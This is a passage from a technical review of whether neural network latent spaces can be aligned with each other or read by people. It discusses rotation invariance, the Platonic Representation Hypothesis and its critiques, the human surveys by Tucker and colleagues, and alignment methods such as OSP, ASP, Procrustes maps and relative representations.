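with the same matrix for every input, so one set of codes is a linear transformation of the other. A code of $q$ numbers needs $q$ independent equations and therefore at least $q + 1$ classes. Language models usually meet this condition easily, because they choose among tens of thousands of word pieces and their codes contain far fewer numbers.

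The simplest prototype case network, with one prototype per class and weights of −1, is equivalent to a linear layer, so the argument applies to it with an added constant. But ten digits give only nine equations, which can determine at most nine of the code's 40 dimensions. These are the dimensions of the flat sheet through the ten prototypes. The class probabilities leave at least 31 dimensions undetermined.

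Equal outputs don't fix the distances, even in the dimensions they do determine. In the earlier small example, the prototypes lie at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the code (0.5, 0.2) gives probabilities of 0.85, 0.12 and 0.03. A second network could place its prototypes at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 2) and encode the same image at (1.75, 0.2). Its squared distances are 3.10, 5.10 and 6.30, which give exactly the same probabilities. The second network matches the first on every image if it halves the first coordinate of each of the first network's codes and adds 1.5. Two images that were 1 apart along that axis are then 0.5 apart. The clustering terms would penalize the second network more, because its code lies much further from the nearest prototype. These terms rule out some of the stretching that the outputs allow, but they permit every rotation.

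The outputs of real networks never agree exactly. Roeder and colleagues found that representations came closer to a linear match with more data, larger networks and longer training. But *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that nearly equal outputs don't guarantee nearly matching representations.

The square shows how this can happen. Suppose system E has the same layout as A, but with classes 2 and 3 swapped, so that class 2 lies opposite class 1. If both systems have weights of −5, each gives the right class a probability of 99.99%, and no probability differs between them by more than 0.00005. They also have the same classification error and clustering term. Yet their distance tables correlate at −0.5, and no linear transformation turns one layout into the other. Any linear transformation of A would keep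 classes 1 and 3 opposite each other, but in E they are neighbours.

Nielsen and colleagues use a general version of this rearrangement in their proof. They also found substantial differences between the codes of CIFAR-10 networks that performed similarly well. They define a stricter measure for comparing outputs, based on logarithms of probabilities, and networks that are close enough by this measure are guaranteed to have similar codes. For an image of class 1, A gives class 3 a probability of about 0.000000002 and E gives it about 0.00005. Ordinary training hardly distinguishes the two values, but E's is 22,000 times A's. On artificial data, wider networks were closer by this measure and had more similar codes.

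Another approach leaves the coordinates undetermined. Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, prove that data can still determine meaningful distances, angles and volumes in a latent space under very mild conditions. These distances can't simply be the straight-line ones that a prototype case network uses, because stretching the latent space changes those, and a decoder can undo a stretch as easily as a rotation.

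### Do large networks converge?

Some researchers expect the differences to shrink as networks grow. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of real things. The researchers liken images and text to shadows of the same world.

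"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared pairs of networks by finding each input's nearest neighbours in both and measuring the fraction that matched. Among 78 vision networks, those that could solve more tasks were more alike. Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with vision networks on which items in a set of captioned Wikipedia pictures were neighbours, even though the language models had learned only from text.

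Huh and colleagues suggest several reasons. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also give a mathematical argument for certain networks that learn which observations tend to occur together. At the optimum, the codes of observations $a$ and $b$ satisfy

$$f(a)\cdot f(b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c$$

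where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that both occur close together in time and $c$ is a constant. If two things occur together ten times as often as chance would predict, for example, the dot product is 2.3 plus the constant. If every event had exactly one picture and one description, pictures and descriptions would have the same statistics, so both networks would learn the same dot products.

Real pictures and descriptions don't match one to one, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that networks can't fully converge if their inputs contain different information. Their highest alignment score between vision and language networks was only 0.16, and they leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or real disagreement.

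In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measured it. Many measures that compare whole tables of similarities give even unrelated codes a positive score. This score rises with the number of coordinates per code relative to the number of inputs, so wider networks look more alike. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which favours deeper networks because they have more layers that could match by chance.

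To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions, repeated the comparison many times and found the score $\tau$ that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceeded. The corrected score is $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, or 0 if the original score $s$ is below $\tau$. They tested 204 pairs of vision and language models. After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its alignment with vision fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one common measure of whole tables, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. However, the distances to those neighbours didn't match across models. The researchers therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, named after Aristotle, that networks converge on which things are near each other.

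Even shared neighbours may be a coarse form of agreement. The tests used 1,024 pictures and counted the ten nearest neighbours of each, about 1% of the set. In a set that small, a vision network and a language model may pick the same neighbour for a car because there is only one other car. With millions of pictures, the vision network can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption that names the same make of car. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the set to 15 million, and the agreement between a vision network and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The agreement stayed stable when they counted the nearest 1% instead of the nearest ten. They also found that the most recent language models did better on tests of reasoning and knowledge, but their alignment with vision had levelled off.

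Two networks that work with the same kind of data agree much better. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models scored between 0.35 and 0.62 for shared neighbours on the enlarged sets. On ImageNet photographs, Koepke and colleagues measured RSA correlations of about 0.95 between vision networks from the same family and 0.82 between families. Agreement between vision and language models was only 51–58% of that between vision networks. Longer captions raised agreement up to 100–250 words and then made little difference, so missing detail in the text can't explain the whole gap.

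*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues confused whether agreement is local or global with whether it concerns which items are related or how far apart they are. The paper measures global agreement by linking all the items in each system into the tree with the shortest total length and counting the links that two trees share. This agreement also survived the correction and generally rose with model size.

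They then required the distances to match as well, multiplying each shared link by $e^{-|\log(d_A/d_B)|/\tau}$, where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are its rescaled lengths in the two systems and $\tau$ is now a tolerance. A link that is 10% longer in one system counts for 0.91 if $\tau$ is 1, and for 0.39 if $\tau$ is 0.1. At these settings, the trees kept 83% and 35% of their original agreement, and the figures for neighbours were similar. Stricter settings lower the score by design, but the rise with model size also flattened, which is more informative.

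However, the shortest tree mostly links close neighbours, and its scores correlated with the neighbour scores at 0.968, so it may be a less independent test of global structure than its name suggests. You et al. used the same 1,024 pictures, so the objection about small sets applies to their results too.

Some critics object to the interpretation rather than the measurements. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that codes from different kinds of data share structure, but argues that representations can't converge to the events in the world because those events are not themselves a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem from philosophy. If a code responds to both horses and cows in poor light, correlations alone can't establish whether it represents "horse" or "horse or dimly lit cow". Two networks could therefore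 have matching similarities without representing the same thing.

### Shared distances and shared coordinates

The hypothesis of Huh and colleagues is compatible with the rotation example. They define alignment by comparing tables of similarities, and their formula fixes the dot products between codes, which a rotation leaves unchanged. Systems A and B would score perfectly on this measure, although neither can classify a single code from the other. If all networks converged in this sense, their distances would match, but each network could still have its own orientation.

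Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, observed almost exactly this in CLIP, SigLIP and FLAVA, large networks that learn to give a picture and its caption similar codes. The training loss depends only on dot products within one network, so rotating all its codes together doesn't change the loss. The codes that two such networks gave the same picture had a cosine similarity close to zero. A single rotation or reflection, applied after centring the codes, raised it to about 0.8–0.9. For centred codes of length 1, this corresponds to a rise in semantic alignment from about −1 to between −0.2 and −0.1.

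The researchers fitted the rotation using only pictures, but it also aligned the captions. More flexible transformations fitted the pictures better but the captions worse, which suggests that the networks differed mainly by a rotation. Distances between points were similar across the networks, even though the coordinates had almost nothing in common.

It's less clear that small prototype case networks share even their distances. Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems that perform well on many tasks, and say that systems built for one narrow purpose might not converge. A network that only recognises digits has a narrow purpose like this, though its decoder forces it to keep more information than the labels require.

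Even when two networks share the same distances, aligning them requires finding the rotation between them, and a collection of the partner's codes may not be enough to do that. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, tried to align real networks by matching the overall distributions of their codes, without pairs of codes for the same input. This didn't recover a meaningful match between individual inputs. In the square, the distributions already match because A and B use the same four points equally often, so the points alone don't show that each stands for a different class in the two systems.

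## Could people use the latent space of a prototype case network?

In experiments published in 2022, Tucker and colleagues found that people could use the network's latent space well for only one of four tasks, telling odd digits from even ones. People did moderately well at identifying digits, and no better than guessing on two tasks about hand movements. The researchers had thought it plausible that the network's design was enough to match human representations, and their study seems to be the only direct test of that idea.

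The researchers measured pragmatic alignment, with a person either encoding for the network or classifying its codes.

### Four tasks

Two tasks used the MNIST digits. One was to identify the digit, and the other was to say whether it was odd or even.

The other two used recordings of people placing bolts in eight holes on a table. A motion-capture system recorded the position of a gloved hand 50 times a second, and the researchers cut the recordings into one-second pieces of 150 numbers each. In the target task, the answer was the hole the hand would go to next. This is sometimes impossible to predict, because the movement of a hand fetching a new bolt may not show where the bolt will go. In the crossing task, the input was two of these pieces, and the answer was whether one hand's path passed over the other's. A robot working beside people would need to predict both.

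Tucker and colleagues gave the prototype case network 10 prototypes for each digit task, 8 for targets and 64 for crossings. They compared it with a plain autoencoder, which has an encoder, a decoder and a classifier but no prototypes, and with networks that had learned, from example codes, a layout the researchers had designed for people. One layout arranged the ten digits like telephone keys, and another put even digits on the left and odd ones on the right. For hand movements, one layout had a ray of points for each hole, and another used a 16-by-16-pixel sketch of the hand's path instead of a point. Some of these guided networks learned by the researchers' own method, Adversarially Guided Self-Play (ASP), and the others by an older method, Observationally Augmented Self-Play (OSP). The researchers trained ten copies of each combination of task, layout and method, for a total of over 200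 networks.

### Two roles

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and probably had no background in machine learning. The researchers discarded the answers of anyone who failed a simple check question. Each survey began with a short explanation and examples that each showed an input, the machine's code for it and the machine's answer.

In one survey, people saw an input, such as a handwritten 8, and picked the code they thought most likely to make the machine answer correctly. One option was the machine's own code for that input, and the rest were codes that led the machine to other answers. The digit and target tasks had five options, and the other tasks had two.

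In the other survey, people classified codes from the machine. They saw only a code, such as a point on a map, and had to give the answer the task required, such as the digit or the hole.

### Choosing codes

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the number of responses in brackets. The last column shows the guided network that did best on each task.

| Task | Guessing | Prototype case network | Plain autoencoder | Best guided network |
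|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even | 50 | 65 (110) | 69 (120) | 62 (130) |
| Digit | 20 | 53 (100) | 33 (70) | 68 (50) |
| Crossing | 50 | 56 (50) | 65 (80) | 79 (140) |
| Target | 20 | 27 (50) | 31 (40) | 63 (70) |

If the responses are independent, the standard error of a percentage is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the share of correct answers and $n$ is the number of responses. For the prototype case network, this is about 5 percentage points on both digit tasks, 7 on crossings and 6 on targets. Its scores on the hand movements are therefore consistent with guessing.

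The digit task gives the best evidence for the prototype case network. People chose the right code 20 percentage points more often with it than with the plain autoencoder, although neither network had learned a layout designed for people. They also did much better than with the OSP network that had learned the telephone layout, which scored only 26%. The ASP network with the telephone layout scored 15 points higher than the prototype case network, but this difference was significant only at the 10% level.

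The scores on odd and even digits suggest that the survey itself was hard. The ASP network's layout for this task is very simple, with even digits on one side and odd digits on the other, yet people picked the right one of two codes only 61% of the time. In another survey, people made their own codes for this network by clicking on the map, and the machine answered correctly 99% of the time, though people could make a correct code by copying a point from the examples. The low scores when people chose between two codes can't all come from a mismatch between the network's representation and the person's, so comparisons between networks are more informative than the percentages alone.

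Tucker and colleagues regarded the clicking survey as a proof of concept and tried it only with ASP networks. For digits, the machine got the right answer from people's points 70% of the time. People could also sketch hand paths from which the machine identified the correct hole. Since copying an example was enough, people might well have managed the same with a prototype case network whose clusters were clearly separated.

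### Classifying codes

People did better with the prototype case network in this role on odd and even digits, but worse on targets.

| Task | Guessing | Prototype case network | Plain autoencoder | Best guided network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even | 50 | 82 (110) | 75 (140) | 82 (150) |
| Digit | 10 | 30 (130) | 24 (70) | 52 (50) |
| Crossing | 50 | 55 (40) | 56 (60) | 68 (40) |
| Target | 12.5 | 5 (130) | 34 (150) | 53 (130) |

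The standard errors for the prototype case network are about 4 points on each of the two digit tasks, 8 on crossings and 2 on targets. On odd and even digits, it tied with the ASP network, whose layout the researchers had designed for that task. Averaged over the two roles, its score there was 73.5%, the highest of any network, but the plain autoencoder (72%) and the ASP network (71.5%) were too close for the ranking to be meaningful.

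On digits, people were right three times as often as they would have been by guessing. But the lead over the plain autoencoder had shrunk to 6 points, less than the standard error of the difference (about 6.5).

People did worse on targets than if they had guessed. They gave six or seven right answers out of 130, where guessing would have given about 16. If the responses were independent, guessing would produce a score this low only about once in a hundred times. People who can't read a code should end up guessing, so participants may have followed a consistent rule that was wrong. For example, they might have assumed that the holes appear on the map in the same order as on the table. Tucker and colleagues don't discuss the result.

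They also don't report how accurate each network was on its own in this survey. If a network encodes a movement towards hole 2 the way it normally encodes one towards hole 5, a person who reads the code perfectly will still give the wrong answer. This is less of a problem in the choosing survey, where only one question in ten used an input that the machine had misclassified.

### How certain are the scores?

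The standard errors above are probably too small. Each survey had ten questions, so 50 responses came from about five completed surveys, and one person who misunderstood the instructions could affect ten answers. If the answers within a survey have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average is $1 + 9\rho$ times what it would be for independent answers. A correlation of 0.1 would raise a standard error of 5 points to about 7. The lead over the plain autoencoder in choosing digit codes would then be just under two standard errors instead of 2.7.

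The published counts also seem to be rounded. No whole number of correct answers out of 50 comes to 27%, for instance.

Networks with the same design can also differ. In *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces*, Tucker, Li and colleagues (2021) tested people on five networks they had trained in the same way. They report an average of 70% with a standard error of 5 points. They had about 300 responses per network, or 1,500 in total, so sampling error would be only about 1 point if the responses were independent. If they calculated the standard error across the five networks, individual networks typically differed from the average by about 11 points. The 2022 scores combine up to ten networks, each with few responses, so chance differences in training could explain part of any gap.

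Finally, the last column of each table shows the best of several guided networks, chosen after their results were known, so its scores are somewhat higher than they would be in a repeat of the experiment. This can't explain the 48-point gap on targets, but it could explain some of the smaller gaps.

### What people had to learn

The surveys didn't test whether a network's code was already familiar to people. Tucker and colleagues reproduce the instructions for one of the digit surveys, which compare the machine's code to a foreign language and tell people to work out its meaning from examples. In each example, an X on a map marks the code for an image. Coloured dots mark the codes of other images, and each dot's colour shows the digit in its image. People can therefore read a code by checking the colour of the dots around the X.

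The orientation of the map therefore matters much less for people than for machines. The prototype case network's clusters of odd and even digits lay at unexpected angles, but people still classified its codes just as well as they classified codes from the network with even digits on the left. People can adjust to an unfamiliar orientation after a few examples, but a second machine with a fixed map can't.

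People have more to learn when there are ten clusters. Tucker and colleagues describe the network's layout of the digits as unintuitive, and a familiar layout such as a telephone keypad may be easier to remember. The separation between clusters also matters. The ASP and OSP networks had learned the same keypad layout, but people chose the right code 68% of the time with the ASP network and 26% of the time with the OSP network. The researchers attribute this difference to the sharper boundaries between the ASP network's clusters. The prototype case network's clustering terms also separate its codes, which probably helps explain its advantage over the plain autoencoder.

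The 15-point gap between the keypad network and the prototype case network could therefore come from the layout, the sharpness of the clusters or both. To find out, researchers could keep the keypad network's clusters but shuffle which digit belongs to which key. If people did just as well, the familiar order wouldn't matter.

A layout designed for people also has to suit the task. When people named digits from the codes of a network that had learned only to separate even and odd digits into left and right halves, they were right 30% of the time, the same as with the prototype case network. Someone who could always tell which half a code was in would still have to guess among five digits, and would be right 20% of the time.

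People can sometimes work out what a code means from its position among other codes, without seeing an example of its class. In the 2021 experiment, two networks had learned to communicate about photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, using ten prototypes in a two-dimensional space. Participants saw eight prototypes with English labels and one without, then chose whether the unlabelled one referred to a photograph of an animal or one of a vehicle. They chose correctly 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 66% when the points came from a language model's codes for the class names.

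But the designers had encouraged this arrangement. Training gave the networks 0.75 points for confusing two animals or two vehicles, and nothing for confusing an animal with a vehicle. An animal's prototype would therefore tend to lie among other animals, and people only had to notice which group the unlabelled point was in. The training loss of a prototype case network does not favour some confusions over others in this way. If the network places an 8 near a 3, it does so because the images or labels make this useful, and people may or may not expect it.

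### Codes without pictures

The 2022 surveys seem to have left out decoded prototypes, the pictures used to explain the 2018 network's classifications. Tucker and colleagues describe a survey in which people saw codes and example answers, but they don't mention any such pictures.

They apparently collected some data with pictures too. In a drafting note left in a copy of the article on one author's website, Tucker explains removing the "PCN Decoded" data because the article was already too long, and says the results would have made "a stronger and more solid case". The journal's republished text contains neither the note nor the data. The name suggests that people saw decoded images, and the case was presumably the one for ASP, which would mean the pictures didn't close the gap. But without a description of the condition or any scores, this is only a guess.

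Pictures might have helped most with hand movements. Tucker and Shah later trained their version of the network on similar recordings and decoded its prototypes into paths through three-dimensional space. With 16 prototypes for the eight holes, the network learned several kinds of movement towards the same hole, such as a short motion close to it and a longer loop from further away. Tucker and Shah describe the paths as human-like. Someone who saw one could probably name the hole it ended at, but Tucker and Shah didn't test this with people.

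Even a perfect score with pictures wouldn't show that people share the network's representation, because they could read the digit in the picture of the nearest prototype. The surveys without pictures come closer to testing this, but they mostly measure how quickly people learn a new representation.

The tested networks also differed from the 2018 network in the size of their codes. A code has to be simple enough to display, so the digit networks used two dimensions instead of 40. Ten clusters have little room in two dimensions, so their arrangement may depend more on what fits than on which digits look alike. For hand movements, the researchers trained some prototype case networks with two-dimensional codes and others with 16-by-16-pixel codes, which looked like noise when displayed. The results have only one column for the prototype case network, so it isn't clear which kind of code produced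 the poor scores on these tasks.

### Knowing when the machine will fail

In another survey, people saw an input and the machine's code for it, and rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that the machine would answer correctly. Someone who sees an 8 whose code lies among the 7s should expect a mistake. The machine was wrong on five of the ten questions by design, and people learned after each rating whether it had been right.

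Tucker and colleagues measured how well confidence matched the outcome by fitting a straight line to the outcomes (1 for right, 0 for wrong) against the ratings and multiplying its slope by 100. The result is 1 for someone who always answers 100 when the machine is right and 0 when it is wrong. It is 0 if the ratings are unrelated to the outcome. The last column shows the best guided network.

| Task | Prototype case network | Plain autoencoder | Best guided network |
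|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even | 0.37 (90) | 0.06 (100) | 0.56 (130) |
| Digit | 0.27 (80) | 0.13 (120) | 0.47 (110) |
| Crossing | 0.20 (90) | 0.22 (80) | 0.39 (100) |
| Target | 0.26 (70) | 0.11 (90) | 0.43 (70) |

For the prototype case network, only the slope for odd and even digits, 0.37, differs significantly from zero. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 30 points, that slope would mean that people were on average about 13 points more confident when the machine was right than when it was wrong. The other three slopes are also positive, which is mildly encouraging, but all four would be positive by chance one time in 16 if each were equally likely to be positive or negative.

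The slope doesn't measure how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones. Someone who cautiously rates every right answer 60 and every wrong one 40 separates them perfectly but gets a slope of 5, far from the ideal value of 1. The researchers found that the type of network changed people's overall confidence in all four tasks, but clearly changed how confidence varied with the outcome only in the two tasks that used digits.

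A more recent experiment suggests that prototypes can help people anticipate failures. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a study in which 25 people saw prototypes for the actions of a program driving a simulated racing car, and another 25 saw no explanation. When the car failed in conditions unlike those in its training, people who saw no explanation tended to overestimate its safety, while those who saw prototypes rated it more accurately. The prototypes didn't increase people's overall confidence. This is clearer evidence than the 2022 slopes because it includes a comparison with people who saw no explanation, but the program wasn't a prototype case network and people didn't have to read its codes.

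### Later tests

No later study seems to have repeated the 2022 surveys with a prototype case network. An August 2024 copy of the journal's page for the article by Tucker and colleagues lists no citations in Crossref, a database of scholarly publications.

The closest successor may be *Human-Guided Complexity-Controlled Abstractions* (2023). In its study, 80 people saw groupings of ten kinds of clothing and chose which of four versions of a network best represented each grouping. Some saw the network's prototypes, and others saw only a graph of its error during training. The study tested whether prototypes help people select a suitable network, not whether people can exchange codes with one. Its networks also had a different design.

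Most other studies show people pictures instead of codes. Davoodi and colleagues argue that people who understand a decision should be able to predict it "from the same information it uses". By that standard, a test would have to give people the distances as well as the pictures.

### The missing test with machines

Tucker and colleagues also doubted that a prototype case network's latent space would match those of other machines, but they didn't test this. They left the network out of their experiments with pairs of machines because its designers hadn't intended it to work with other machines, and because it can't use a partner's codes to guide its own. The main reason to expect a mismatch is therefore the argument from rotation. Nobody seems to have published how accurately one trained prototype case network classifies another's codes.

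The experiment would take little computing. Researchers could train ten networks on the same digits from different random starting weights, then let each one classify the codes of the other nine. They should report the score for every pair as well as the average. Suppose each network puts odd and even digits in two compact clusters on opposite sides of a centre that all the networks share, with a random orientation. If two networks' orientations differ by less than 90 degrees, each will classify nearly all of the other's codes correctly, and otherwise nearly all of them wrongly. The average would be about 50%, the same as guessing, even though almost every pair would score near 0% or 100%.

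They could then use a few inputs that both networks had encoded to fit a rotation or reflection between the latent spaces, and measure accuracy again on new inputs. If accuracy rose to the networks' normal level, the spaces would differ only in orientation. If it stayed low, the spaces would also differ in which digits are close together, and a partner would have to learn more than the orientation.

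## Can a latent space be trained to match a partner's?

A network can learn a partner's latent space if its training includes examples of the partner's codes. A few examples can be enough when the partner is another network. People are harder to match because a network can learn only from their similarity judgements, not from their codes.

### Learning a convention from examples

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019) studied a related problem in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*. In one of their games, ten simulated drivers moved around a grid. Each gained 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 5 for hitting another driver. Some groups learned to keep left and others to keep right, and a driver from one kind of group did badly when placed in the other.

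Observationally augmented self-play (OSP) combines practice with imitation. A newcomer practises in a simulation with partners that are also learning, and a second loss term penalises it for acting differently from the existing group in a few recorded situations. Practice leads to a workable convention, and the recordings make that convention more likely to be the group's own. Twenty recorded actions, two from each driver, were enough to teach the newcomer which side of the road to drive on, but only when it also practised.

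In another game, a speaker used symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to go to. With 20 symbols, there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol. A new speaker could learn by imitation alone, because it only has to match three landmarks to three symbols. A new listener also has to learn how to move, and it needed the practice as well as imitation.

Tucker and colleagues applied OSP to latent spaces. The partner is a finished network that never changes. The new network has its own encoder $f$, decoder and classifier, and learns from the usual labelled images plus a few paired data, which are images together with the partner's codes for them. Its loss is

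$$L_{\text{OSP}} = \alpha_1 E + \alpha_2 R + \alpha_3\, \frac{1}{n_P}\sum_{i=1}^{n_P} \|f(\mathbf{x}_i) - \mathbf{z}_i\|^2$$

$E$ and $R$ measure classification and reconstruction errors, as in a prototype case network. The partner's code for image $\mathbf{x}_i$ is $\mathbf{z}_i$, $n_P$ is the number of pairs, and the $\alpha$s are weights that the designers choose. If the partner encodes an image of an 8 as (1, 0) and the new network encodes it as (0, 1), that pair contributes a squared distance of 2.

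### Adding a critic

Tucker and colleagues' own method, adversarially guided self-play (ASP), also uses codes from the partner without the matching inputs. Such unpaired data are often easier to get. The researchers point out, for example, that English sentences are much easier to collect than sentences paired with the ideas behind them.

ASP adds another network, the critic, which learns to tell the partner's codes from the new network's. If $a(\mathbf{z})$ is the critic's estimate of the probability that a code came from the partner, the new network's loss is

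$$L_{\text{ASP}} = L_{\text{OSP}} - \alpha_4\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log a(f(\mathbf{x}_i))$$

Before weighting, a code that the critic rates 90% likely to be the partner's adds 0.11 to the sum, while one rated 1% likely adds 4.6. The new network therefore learns to spread its codes over the latent space as the partner does.

Training with a critic can backfire if there are too few unpaired codes. With only one, the critic would push the new network to give every input the same code. Tucker and colleagues say this is easy to notice, because the new network fools the critic while getting worse at its task.

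To estimate how much the critic helps, they counted the ways to assign a fixed set of codes to a fixed set of inputs. With $N$ inputs and $M$ codes, there are $M^N$ possible mappings. If the critic forces the new network to use code $k$ for exactly $n_k$ inputs, as the partner does, the number falls to

$$\frac{N!}{n_1!\, n_2! \cdots n_M!}$$

The table applies this to ten inputs when the partner uses all its codes equally often.

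| Codes | All mappings | Mappings left by the critic | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,024 | 252 | 24.6% |
| 5 | 9,765,625 | 113,400 | 1.2% |
| 10 | 10,000,000,000 | 3,628,800 | 0.04% |

Uneven use leaves fewer. If the partner gives nine inputs one code and the tenth input the other, only ten mappings remain.

In exact counts, the critic rules out a larger share of the mappings as the number of codes rises. Tucker and colleagues conclude instead that the critic's advantage is greatest when there are few codes compared with inputs, but they rely on an approximation of the formula that drops constants that matter when there are nearly as many codes as inputs. But more codes also leave more mappings to choose from, 3.6 million instead of 252, so the new network needs more information from elsewhere.

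### Why the new network still needs pairs

The critic only compares collections of codes, so it can't detect that the new network has put the 2s where the partner puts the 7s. The other terms don't prevent this either, because the new network's own classifier and decoder learn that this part of the latent space means 2.

In the 2020 experiments, ASP without pairs produced a latent space with the same shape as the partner's but with the wrong digits in the clusters. Eight pairs were enough to correct this. They can include at most eight of the ten digits, so the shape of the partner's latent space must have helped to place the rest.

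In the earlier example with four classes at the corners of a square, the critic can't distinguish between the 24 ways to assign the classes to the corners. Finding the right one generally takes three pairs. If the new network already has the same distances between classes as the partner, two pairs are enough, because only the square's eight rotations and reflections remain. One pair reduces these to two mirror images, and a second pair from a neighbouring corner identifies the right one.

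Longer codes make this harder. Without other clues, determining a rotation or reflection in $q$ dimensions generally takes $q$ independent pairs, so a code of 40 numbers could need 40.

### Results with machine partners

For their 2022 paper, Tucker and colleagues trained ten plain autoencoders with two-dimensional codes for each of the four tasks they also used with people. They then trained ten new networks with each method to match these partners, using 4 pairs for crossing hand paths, 8 for odd and even digits, 16 for the target of a hand movement and 32 for identifying digits. On every task, ASP brought the networks' codes significantly closer to the partners' codes than OSP did, and the mixed teams classified significantly more inputs correctly with ASP.

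In the 2020 paper, Tucker and colleagues measured how close the match was by connecting one network's encoder to the other's decoder and calculating the reconstruction error on digits. Each code had 32 numbers, and they used 2,048 unpaired codes. As a rule of thumb, an error of 0.06 meant that the decoder drew the right digit, and 0.006 meant that it also reproduced the handwriting. With 16 pairs, ASP began to do better than just getting the digit right. With 32, its pictures were nearly as good as those of a network decoding its own codes. In this and each of two other kinds of task, there was some number of pairs at which ASP did as well as the other methods did with twice as many.

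The advantage disappeared with very few pairs, when neither method could find the right layout, and with many pairs, when OSP didn't need the critic. With 32 pairs, ASP's reconstructions improved as the code grew from 8 to 32 numbers, then got worse with longer codes. Tucker and colleagues think longer codes first helped by carrying more detail, then hurt by allowing too many possible rotations.

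### Fitting a map between finished networks

If both networks already work, it may be enough to translate one's codes into the other's. The simplest map is a rotation or reflection $Q$ that brings the codes $\mathbf{z}^A_i$ of one network as close as possible to the other's codes $\mathbf{z}^B_i$ for the same inputs. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution:

$$M = \sum_i \mathbf{z}^B_i (\mathbf{z}^A_i)^\top = U S V^\top, \qquad Q = U V^\top$$

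The singular value decomposition $M = USV^\top$ splits $M$ into a rotation or reflection, a stretch along the axes ($S$) and a second rotation or reflection. Leaving out the stretch gives $Q = UV^\top$.

In the square example, system B uses the same square as system A, turned by 90 degrees. The codes for class 1 are (1, 0) in A and (0, 1) in B, and those for class 2 are (0, 1) and (−1, 0). These two pairs give

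$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which also sends A's codes for classes 3 and 4 to the right corners. B's accuracy on A's codes rises from 0 to 100% without any training. This makes the method a natural rival to ASP, but Tucker and colleagues don't seem to have tried it.

*Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment* (2023) uses such maps to connect the encoder of one finished network to the later layers of another, which researchers call stitching. In *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026) compare a map fitted to 1,024 pairs with one found without any. To find the second map, they set all codes to length 1 and search for the rotation or reflection $Q$ that maximises

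$$J(Q) = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i,j} e^{-\theta_{ij}^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the first network's $i$-th code, after rotation, and the second network's $j$-th code. If $\sigma$ is 10°, two codes 5° apart contribute 0.88 and two codes 30° apart contribute 0.01. The score is therefore high when dense regions of one latent space lie on dense regions of the other. The table gives the percentage of test images that the stitched networks classified correctly.

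| Dataset | Map fitted to 1,024 pairs | Map found without pairs |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 96.8 | 96.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 73.5 | 72.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.5 | 31.2 |

This is consistent with the ASP experiments, where the digits ended up in the wrong clusters without pairs, because an encoder that is still learning can put any digit in any cluster. A rotation, by contrast, can't change which clusters are neighbours, so if 3s lie near 8s in both networks, this helps to identify the right orientation. The two networks in each test also had the same design and learned the same task, which makes it more likely that their distances matched.

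The method fails if the latent space is too symmetrical. For example, a square fits onto itself in eight ways, all with the same score. The search can also stop at a poor fit, so Narayanaswamy and colleagues started it from 50 random positions and kept the best result, which took about an hour. For more complicated latent spaces, such as CLIP's, they often still needed pairs.

### Anchors and prototypes

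Another approach is to avoid coordinates altogether. In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) describe each input by its similarity to a fixed list of other inputs, called anchors:

$$\mathbf{r}(\mathbf{x}) = \big(\cos(\mathbf{z}, \mathbf{a}_1),\ \cos(\mathbf{z}, \mathbf{a}_2),\ \dots,\ \cos(\mathbf{z}, \mathbf{a}_m)\big)$$

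Here $\mathbf{a}_j$ is the network's own code for anchor $j$, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two codes. If the anchors in the square example are an image of class 1 and an image of class 2, both systems describe class 3 as (−1, 0), although their codes for it are different. The description doesn't change when a latent space is rotated, reflected or rescaled, but it does change when the space is shifted, so the codes need to be centred first.

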